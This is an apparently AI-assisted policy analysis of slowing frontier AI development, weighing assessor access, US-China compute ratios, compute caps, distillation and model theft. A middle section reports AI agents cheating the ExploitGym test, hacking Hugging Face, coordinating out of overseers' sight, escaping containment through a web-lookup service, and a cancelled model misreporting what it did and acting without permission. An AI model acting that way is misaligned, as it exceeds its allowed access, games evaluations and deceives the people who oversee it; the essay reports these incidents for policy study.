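But a range of 1.3 to 3 is very wide for a regime that may have to distinguish a 0.57% risk from a 1% risk. It is also much easier to estimate how fast a company's models improve than how likely they are to take over. With months of employee-like access, assessors could probably tell which of two companies was being more careful, or notice that one had recently become much more dangerous. That would be enough to support a limit with a few broad levels of risk, but not one set to a tenth of a percentage point.

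Outsiders would find it hard to check even a rough judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, but Cotra argues that other scientists need to see the evidence to tell competent assessors from overly friendly ones. A government regulator with the right to read the unredacted version could do some of that checking.

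The proposed regime would also need far more assessors than exist today. METR spent eleven weeks on one main question at one company, while the regime would require several organisations to update a full risk estimate for every company, possibly each month. Permanent teams would help because they wouldn't have to start from scratch each time. Still, Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who described METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

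### Access that a company can't withdraw

All this access was voluntary. A company could leave the Frontier Risk Report pilot without any public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needed to stay on good terms with the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

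The terms of outside review have varied even at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement that let the company veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post saw this as the proposal's weak point. A company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it, then restrict auditors' access once an audit would hold back its training. Under a binding risk limit, the companies closest to the limit would have the most to gain from restricting access.

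Another reader replied that banking had solved this problem decades ago. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, so they can arrive unannounced and a bank effectively can't refuse them. An AI law could give risk assessors the same right and penalize a company that withheld records or shut them out. It could also require the company to stop using its newest models for research until the assessors regained access, which would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

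Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

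A legal right of access would answer Gyges's first objection but not the second. The people who understand frontier models best often know each other, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small group of assessors. The averaging in the August proposal helps a little, because an assessor with friends at a company would only partly determine the result. A law could also require assessors to disclose such ties and bar them from assessing companies where the ties are close.

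Anthropic has set itself a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

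## The nine-to-one compute advantage and what it buys

All these limits would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on, so their cost depends partly on how big an advantage the US has to begin with. People usually measure that advantage in months, but Parrack thinks the number of chips matters more. The argument has five steps:

1. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
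2. More compute makes research faster, because a company can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. One leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.
3. If the US used up some of its lead to improve safety and security, it could then match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute. Or it could spend twice as much on research as China and pull ahead again.
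4. The rest of its compute could run AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. Even with models no better than China's, the US would have about nine times as many.
5. So pacing would put at risk a research lead of a few months, while the US kept a compute lead of several years.

Parrack treats the workers as a fallback in case faster research doesn't work out, so the conclusion could still hold if compute matters less for research. It would fail if the nine-to-one ratio were badly wrong.

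### Where a ratio of nine comes from

To compare the two countries' compute, analysts have to add up many kinds of chip. Like Epoch AI, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic (a fast, low-precision kind) by that of an H100. Deciding which chips to count as Chinese is harder, since Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

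Counting chips by owner gives a US advantage over China of close to nine to one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the main US cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, out of 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, with the remaining 1.3 million or so coming from legal imports and Chinese factories.

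| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | US cloud companies' advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| None counted | 1.3 million | 12 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 10 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 8 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 5.5 to 1 |

A ratio of nine would mean about 460,000 smuggled chips, well within Epoch AI's range. The US total should be slightly higher than 16 million, because that figure leaves out companies such as xAI that own their chips but don't run a big cloud business.

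China has probably received more smuggled chips since then. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the power used by the rest of the data centre, it would run about 1.1 million H100s. But American companies have also bought many chips since 2025, so the ratio may not have fallen.

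Rented chips are a bigger uncertainty. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, because cloud providers don't publish the figure. Moving even 670,000 from the US total to China's would lower the ratio from 8 to about 6. At 9 million, Chinese companies would be using more AI compute than American ones, which is hard to believe, but the public data are consistent with a wide range of lower figures.

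Counting chips by location gives a lower ratio than counting them by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an estimate from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. This count leaves American companies' data centres abroad out of the US share, which probably explains much of the difference between the two ratios. Dan Wang also puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November.

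The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has reportedly estimated the compute advantage at 8 to 1 nationally and 10 to 1 for the top five developers. The ratio for developers can be higher because it excludes the large amount of compute used for other work.

Spending gives a rough check on the nine-to-one ratio. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20% of US investment, so the US spends five to seven times as much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that US export controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%. If American companies pay the price without that increase, the US gets 8 to 11 times as much new compute as China.

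Older estimates vary just as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the US had 75% of the performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. *Why America Wins* uses the same shares for advanced chips in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one in November 2025. These estimates come from different counts, so they should not be read as a trend.

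Estimates of new chips can differ even more from estimates of the total stock. In October 2025, Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, estimated that the US would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and none were smuggled. If it allowed sales of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, the ratio would be less than four to one.

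A nine-to-one ratio is therefore defensible for the chips each side owns, though seven or eight to one fits the 2026 data slightly better. The ratio for chips each side can use, including rented ones, is quite possibly six to one or lower.

### From compute to research speed

A company's research speed depends on its own compute, so Parrack uses the 3.5-fold ratio between two leading labs for this step. That ratio is plausible for the largest Chinese companies. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, or about 4.5 times Alibaba's annual rate. Smaller Chinese labs are much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

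Parrack's figures imply a particular relationship between compute and speed. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power *a*, then

3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The exponent is less than one because research is hard to divide up. A lab with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, but some of them will overlap, and others can't start until researchers have seen earlier results.

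| Exponent | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Speed with twice the compute | Compute needed to go twice as fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.2x | 10x |
| 0.51 | 1.9x | 1.4x | 3.9x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |

Parrack's option of spending twice as much on research as China would therefore make American research about 1.4 times as fast as China's. The US lead would still grow, but quite slowly.

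Most of the evidence for the exponent comes from models of AI research. Gan's model also assumes an exponent of 0.5. Under Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for compute, the US lab would be 1.8 times as fast with the same research staff. If AI did all the work, the lab would be 3.5 times as fast, since the exponents for labour and compute add up to one.

The AI Futures Project's simulations also suggest a higher exponent late in AI development. In their median result, takeoff takes six times as long with a tenth of the research compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.78. The 80% interval corresponds to 0.54 to 0.90. These exponents reflect both smaller training runs and fewer experiments, so they don't measure quite the same thing as Parrack's. Still, they support the claim that a compute advantage becomes more valuable as AI takes over research.

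One argument for a lower exponent is that a shortage of compute can make researchers more inventive. Epoch AI notes that labs with little compute have a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while labs with huge training runs have more to lose if a new method fails. DeepSeek has produced some well-known efficiency methods. But Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute developed most of the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, and that some of these advances work better at larger scale.

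### Why the gap hasn't grown faster

If a US lab did its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival, the rival would need almost 23 months to do what the US lab did in a year. The capability gap should then grow quickly, but in April Epoch AI judged that it hadn't changed much over time. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack estimates, or Chinese labs don't have to repeat all the research themselves.

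Copying probably explains part of this, since a rival saves a lot of work just by knowing that an approach succeeds. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months.

Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, may help even more. Epoch AI's best guess is that it lets labs reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. As evidence, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, though its developers also used other methods, so distillation doesn't explain the whole gain. Distillation doesn't require an enormous amount of data. Developers can distil DeepSeek's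 R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

If distillation made a Chinese lab's compute three times as effective, the US lab's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to less than 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8% faster than the Chinese lab's. But distillation helps only while the Chinese lab is catching up, because it needs a better model to learn from. Smaller models also capture less of what the original can do, and a US company could keep its best model private.

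Epoch AI concluded that these shortcuts probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, though they might come close for a 3.5-fold one. A paced American company could in turn learn from Chinese research, especially when the models are open.

### Matching China's research and keeping the rest

Parrack's most striking figure is that the US could match China's research and still have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses. To see where this comes from, count China's total compute as 1 and the US total as 9. If China spends half its compute on research and a single US programme spends the same amount, China has 0.5 left and the US has 8.5:

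(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17.

The ratio rises from 9 to 17 mostly because China chooses to use half its compute for research instead of running AI workers, while the US diverts only an eighteenth of its own. If China used 20% for research, the ratio would be 11.

But the US has several frontier companies. If *n* of them each used as much compute for research as all of China, the ratio would be (9 − 0.5*n*) / 0.5, or 18 − *n*.

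| National advantage | One US programme | Three US labs | Five US labs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 to 1 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 7 to 1 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 to 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Even with a sevenfold national compute advantage and five labs duplicating each other's work, the US would have nine times as much compute for everything else. The exact figure of 17 is sensitive to the assumptions, but the US would keep a large advantage under most of them.

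It's less clear that each lab would have enough compute for its part. Parrack writes that each could match China's research "for a small fraction of its own compute". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had over 1 million at the end of 2025. If China had 2 million and used half for research, matching that research would take almost 60% of OpenAI's compute and perhaps nearly all of Anthropic's.

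Parrack's claim is more plausible if Chinese companies remain separate. If five of them split those million chips equally, a US lab could match any one of them with 200,000 chips, or about 12% of OpenAI's compute.

### What a 15% cap would leave

Parrack argues for pacing in general and doesn't defend a particular cap, but the 3.5-fold ratio makes it possible to test the one that Dean and Larsen propose. Count the Chinese lab's total compute as 1. A 15% cap would leave the US lab with

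0.15 × 3.5 = 0.525

for capabilities research, or about half of everything the Chinese lab has. Whether that is enough depends on how much of its compute the Chinese lab spends on research.

| Chinese lab's research share | US research compute relative to Chinese | US speed, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.51 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.01x | 1.03x | 1.03x |
| 66% | 0.80 | 0.93x | 0.89x | 0.85x |
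| 80% | 0.66 | 0.88x | 0.81x | 0.74x |

If the Chinese lab uses 66% of its compute for research, like Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company before the cap, a US lab under a 15% cap would work about 11% more slowly than its rival. Without the cap, it would work 1.9 times as fast. To match its rival's speed, the US lab would need a cap of about 19%, and to use twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would need a cap of about 38%.

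The Chinese lab would still need time to catch up, because the difference in speed is only 11% and the US lab would start with better models, which can do more research with the same chips. But Parrack's case for regaining lost ground through faster research requires a looser cap than 15%, at least against China's strongest lab. Under the same cap, a US company with ten times its rival's compute would still do research about 1.5 times as fast, even if the rival spent 66% of its compute on research.

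A higher exponent means compute matters more, which normally favours the US. But once the cap leaves the US lab with less research compute than its rival, a higher exponent would put it further behind.

### Nine times as many AI workers

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes an earlier version of the workforce argument. It compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that the number a country can employ depends directly on its compute. With ten times China's compute, the US would have ten times the workforce. This argument doesn't depend on who does research faster.

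The number of AI workers a country has equals the compute it devotes to running AI divided by the compute each worker needs. Nine times the compute therefore gives nine times the workers only if both countries devote the same share to running AI, their models are equally efficient, and there is enough demand for the work.

More efficient Chinese models could reduce the ratio. Chan describes designs from Chinese labs that use less compute and memory for each query, and Epoch AI suggests that these labs may be aiming for cheaper models instead of the most capable ones. If a Chinese model could do the same job with a third of the compute, the American AI workforce would be three times as large as China's instead of nine times. Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence that China has such an advantage. Many of the best Chinese models are also open, so American companies could get the same savings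 by running them on their own chips, unless China kept its most efficient models private.

A country with little compute could also run smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. For simple work, China could get several times as many AI workers this way and lose little quality. It would lose more on difficult work, since small models do much worse on some tests.

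Differences in model quality matter most in long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 60% of its tasks, while one that does so 90% of the time will finish 35%. The better model does 1.7 times as much useful work with the same number of copies. Some tasks will be beyond the weaker model however many copies a country runs. Pacing would reduce any quality advantage the US has, which is why Parrack's figure of nine assumes the models are about equal.

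Counting chips in H100-equivalents also makes the workforce ratio look more precise than it is. Epoch AI warns that the measure is most accurate for training, where computing speed usually matters most. When a model answers a request, memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, is often more important. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China under earlier export rules, has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit computing speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. A count in H100-equivalents would therefore understate how many AI workers a stock of H20s could support.

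Revenue gives some idea of how much AI each country's companies sell. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese companies often charge less, so the gap in the amount of work their models do is probably smaller than the revenue gap. This makes the revenue figures weaker support for a ratio of nine or ten than they first appear.

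A much lower ratio might be enough for cyber defence, one of Parrack's main examples. If China assigned a tenth of its AI workers to attacking American systems, the US could put three defenders against each attacker with about 3% of its own workforce. With a five-to-one advantage, it would need 6%. It would be harder to get hospitals, utilities and thousands of other organisations to let the defenders into their systems and install their fixes.

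In the wider economy, many of the extra AI workers could end up waiting, because they can design a factory quickly but people still have to get the permits, connect the power and build it. China is strong in these areas. Wang notes that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the US, and thinks China is doing a better job of integrating AI throughout its economy. Nine times as many AI workers would probably give the US its largest advantage in software, research and other work that people can do entirely on a computer, and a much smaller one in manufacturing.

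## Whether slowing down would cost the US its lead

In the compute argument, Parrack accepts that pacing might slow American research and asks whether the country could make up the loss. Parrack also claims, more optimistically, that pacing might slow research little or not at all, because companies that hurry lose time to their own accidents. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a series of accidents in 2026.

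### What the accidents cost OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. The agents were in separate test environments and should have been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat for the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. About 700 joined the attack to get the test's answers, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). *OpenAI publishes technical report on how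 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this.

OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and paused training for two weeks. On 18 August it announced stronger security, but on 20 September another agent escaped, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The agent had no direct internet access, but it used a service that looks up web addresses to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models again. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

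| Date in 2026 | Event | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents hack Hugging Face, and OpenAI pauses training | Two weeks |
| 20 September | Another agent escapes, and OpenAI pauses training until about 23 October | About four weeks |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Unclear |

According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the cancelled model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI decided to focus on the safety of its future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

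The two pauses add up to about six weeks, but OpenAI probably lost less research time than that. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that the September pause covered training, testing and tool use with the newest models. Researchers could presumably keep working with older ones. However, OpenAI also abandoned the training run that produced the September escape, which wasted some work from before the pause.

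Parrack gives harm to outsiders as another reason for pacing. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. The agents had got into systems such as a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia.

### Whether a slower pace would have avoided them

Pacing avoids a net delay only if it saves at least as much time as it takes. Six weeks of pauses would take up about 12% of a year. In Gan's equation, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a company would lose the same 12% by cutting capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 52%. A 52% cap could therefore cause no net delay if it prevented every pause. A 15% cap cuts the pace by more than half, so it would avoid a net delay only at a company that would otherwise lose about 27 weeks a year.

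OpenAI's training was on hold more than 40% of the time between 20 July and 23 October. The company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). If those three months proved typical, even a 15% cap would come close to breaking even.

But it's doubtful that a slower pace would have prevented these accidents. Jackson and Ford point out that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the period that the investigators studied. OpenAI had time to act on this warning but missed it. The September escape exploited a gap in network filtering that remained after the August upgrades. Anthropic's accidents had a similarly mundane cause, which could also occur at a slower company. As Cain (2026) describes in *China has subverted the AI race*, Anthropic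 found three occasions in 141,006 tests when Claude had hacked a real company, because environments that should have been sealed were connected to the internet.

However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, slowing the growth of capabilities would give security teams more time to deal with each new generation of agents.

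OpenAI also did a lot of security work while its training was on hold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The company could fix these weaknesses before it resumed training.

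This is better evidence for stopping to fix a known problem than for a constant cap, which doesn't require a company to spend any of the extra time on security. It also comes from one company, and nobody knows how many accidents OpenAI would have had at a lower speed. Parrack writes only that a steadier pace "may not slow the US down at all". That is plausible for a mild limit, but a limit tight enough to delay takeoff by a year would almost certainly lose more time than it saved.

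### The lead in months

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the US had a raw lead of about four to eight months, meaning that Chinese models reached a given capability level that much later than American ones. In November, Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency that the lead was six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. These estimates overlap too much to show that the lead grew.

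Release dates can make the US lead look smaller than it is. Cain notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 15 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the market, and that evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index. But Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, before the government forced Anthropic to suspend it, and the two systems ranked above Kimi K3 were both American. Comparisons of released models also leave out the better ones that American companies keep for internal use.

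In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current US lead doesn't show how long the US could slow down without losing it, because some of China's progress depends on American progress. They would instead ask how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. For the most extreme case, in which the US halted development, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up.

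Comparing the estimates gives a rough idea of how much Chinese labs depend on new American models and methods. With a raw lead of six months, Chinese labs at their present pace would reach today's American frontier in six months. If they would need 12 months after an American halt, losing access to new American models and methods must cut their pace by half. With the same 12 months, the cut would be two-thirds for a lead of four months and one-third for a lead of eight.

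The table applies this to a US company under a 15% cap, which would slow the company to 48% of its former pace according to Gan's equation. It shows how long a Chinese lab would take to catch up.

| Raw US lead | If the Chinese lab keeps its present pace | If its pace falls as much as after a US halt |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 8 months | Never |
| 6 months | 11 months | Over 20 years |
| 8 months | 15 months | 3.5 years |

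In the last column, a larger lead is worse for the US because a lab that can make eight months of progress on its own in a year must be better than one that can make only four. The figure for a six-month lead means that both sides would progress at nearly the same speed.

The actual outcome would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. American models would keep improving under a cap, so Chinese labs would still have advances to copy. Copying could bring them close to the American frontier, but they would need to do research faster than the capped American companies to overtake it.

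All of these figures assume that each month brings about the same amount of progress. During an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could mean a much larger difference in capability than it does today.

### How distillation and theft shorten the lead

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the US. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models to help with research. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and seems comparatively fixable.

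Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, shortens the lead because a lab that is behind can start distilling a model as soon as an American company sells access to it. If American companies developed frontier models more slowly, Chinese labs would have weaker models to learn from.

*America First*, a Substack essay about the July letter, suggests that limits on US companies alone might therefore slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. Without that measurement, the AI Futures Project's one-year figure remains a judgement. The essay adds that US companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would protect the lead from distillation but leave companies with powerful models that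 the public can't examine.

Under the nine-month deployment lag, an American company could sell a new model to customers while its own researchers had to wait to use it. A Chinese lab that got access could use the model for AI research up to nine months before the company that built it could. So a deployment lag needs strong controls on who can use new models, or an equal delay before their public release. A compute cap doesn't give Chinese researchers this head start, but it leaves companies with many more chips to serve customers, which could make large-scale distillation cheaper.

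Theft could wipe out the lead more suddenly, because stolen weights are the model itself, not an imitation. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A national intelligence agency would have far more resources. Harjas worries most about the theft of a superhuman AI researcher, because it would erase the American lead just when the US most needed time for safety work.

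Parrack makes a similar argument and adds that frontier companies aren't on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing capabilities progress while rushing to improve security might even leave the US with a larger lead when AI reaches superhuman levels.

Slowing down could increase the expected US lead if better security made theft sufficiently less likely. Suppose that at full speed the US would reach a dangerous capability eight months ahead of China, but with a 50% chance that China immediately steals the model and erases the lead. The expected lead is then four months. If slowing down cuts the lead to five months but better security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead rises to 4.5 months. If the chance of theft falls only to 30%, the expected lead is 3.5 months, which is shorter than at full speed.

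Whether slowing down improves security depends on what companies do with the extra time. They could improve security without slowing down, since much of the work needs security engineers rather than researchers. Slowing down helps if security takes longer to build than the models it has to protect, which seems likely when the adversary is a state. A government that wants this benefit should require companies to meet security targets while they slow down.

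### If China pools its compute

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the US couldn't. The nine-to-one ratio compares national totals, but American companies do their research separately, so a single Chinese programme could have more compute than any one of them.

By the 2025 estimates in the previous section, China would have about 2 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Under a 15% cap, OpenAI could use 255,000 for capabilities research. If China put half its chips, or a million, into a single programme, its research would be about twice as fast as OpenAI's, using Parrack's exponent. If it split the same million among five companies, OpenAI would be about 13% faster than each of them. OpenAI could match the single programme only by giving up most of the slowdown.

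Parrack's wider argument is a partial answer. Pooling wouldn't give China more chips, and the US would still have far more of them to run AI workers. The US could also raise its cap once it saw that China was pooling, or let American companies combine their research if competition law allowed it.

China would also find it hard to combine its AI companies' work in a single programme. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies, compared with three leading American ones. The programme would have to pool the staff, code and chips of fierce competitors, and some of those chips are in other countries. Keeping the companies separate also has advantages, because they can try different ideas and build on the models that others publish.

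But China may not need to pool all its compute. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many copies. If the Chinese government concentrated enough chips in one programme, it could probably build a competitive model, but the rest of the country would have less compute for using AI.

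This objection is therefore strongest against a very tight cap on each company. It hardly affects Parrack's claim about the number of AI workers.

### If export controls fail

Parrack's second objection is that the US might slow down and then find that its export controls had failed. The US compute advantage depends partly on those controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

Chinese chip factories are unlikely to catch up soon. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project explains that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and its chips perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. The group expected SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it considered crucial for an intelligence explosion, so China would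 probably need some smuggled chips and wafers to keep pace.

That leaves smuggling, legal sales and rented chips as the more likely ways for controls to fail. If these let China triple its compute, a leading US lab under a 15% cap would fall from about 89% to about half the speed of a Chinese lab that uses 66% of its compute for research. Without a cap, the US lab would still be about 8% faster than the Chinese lab. Failed export controls would therefore hurt the US with or without a cap, but much more if it had already committed to a tight one.

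A new American rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. Before the rule, they could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

If the rule works, the US will be able to slow down more safely. Ahmed already counts export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. But it's too early to judge the new rule, because officials could grant many exceptions and Chinese companies could use foreign customers as fronts. Since the US advantage is what justifies the cap, regulators could link the cap to estimates of Chinese compute, so that American companies could do more research if the controls started to fail.

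### If the US loses its lead by accident

Parrack's third objection is that the US might misjudge its position and let China pull ahead. The AI Futures Project's answer is that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

Speeding up would be fairly easy under a compute cap, because the company would still have the chips. It would have to take some away from customers, and researchers might need a while to restart large experiments. Under a deployment lag, researchers could switch to the company's newest models as soon as the government lifted the rule.

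Knowing when to speed up would be harder. Chinese companies may keep their best models private, as American ones do, and the US government would need time to decide that a foreign model was dangerous enough to justify lifting the limit. Under a 15% cap, a Chinese lab that kept its present pace would gain about half a month on the US each month. If the US took four months to recognise the danger and two more to get its research back to full speed, it would lose about three months, or half of a six-month lead, so waiting until the lead had almost gone would be too late.

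The US could decide in advance to lift the limit if its lead shrank to a set length, such as four months, and have intelligence agencies and outside testers regularly update their estimates of the lead. If a false alarm led the US to lift the limit, it would lose some of the extra time for safety, but it could reinstate the limit afterwards.

Parrack's figures also suggest that the US could recover from a small mistake. If a US lab fell three months behind and then did research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, it would catch up in a little over three months. However, the 1.9 figure assumes that both labs have equally good models. If the Chinese lab's models were better at research, the US lab would catch up more slowly, and late in an intelligence explosion it might not catch up at all.

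### The case for extending the lead

People who want the US to pull further ahead can use the same uncertainty to argue against pacing. If AI research starts to speed itself up, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability, and nobody knows how many months would be enough to stay safe. A bigger lead gives the US more room for mistakes, such as misjudging Chinese progress or losing a model to theft.

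The US could also use its lead to slow down later. The AI Futures Project thinks a month is worth more late in takeoff than at the start. By that reasoning, the US should move quickly while its models are fairly safe, build a lead of a year or more, and slow down when the models become dangerous. If it slows down now, it may use up its lead when the extra time helps least.

Anthropic has used two scenarios for 2028 to make a related case for a larger lead. In one, the US tightens export controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which then set the rules for the technology. In the other, it leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thinks the US is most likely to engage China successfully on safety in the first scenario. If the US were far ahead, China would have less to lose from accepting limits and the US could more easily offer them.

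Wang's reason, in Freedom Frequency, has more to do with the two countries' strengths outside AI. Wang says that China is better at building things and that the American head start is only months. Wang argues that Americans need to settle their fears about AI and strengthen their hopes if they want to pull ahead.

josefely (2026), who sympathises with people who want a slowdown, argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral one doesn't work in game-theoretic terms. In the standard version of this argument, each country is better off racing whatever the other does. If China slows down, the US can get ahead by racing, and if China races, the US has to race to keep up. A country that slows down alone just gives its rival an opening.

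These arguments have force, but the game-theoretic one assumes that the two countries' speeds are independent. If Chinese labs get a large part of their progress from American models, a US slowdown would slow China too. The argument for saving the lead until later also assumes that the US can keep the lead it builds. At present, a faster American company mainly produces more valuable models for China to steal or distil.

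Much of Anthropic's plan doesn't require faster American research. Export controls and measures against distillation extend the US lead by slowing China, so the US could adopt them alongside a compute cap. The main conflict is over whether American companies should also run their research at full speed.

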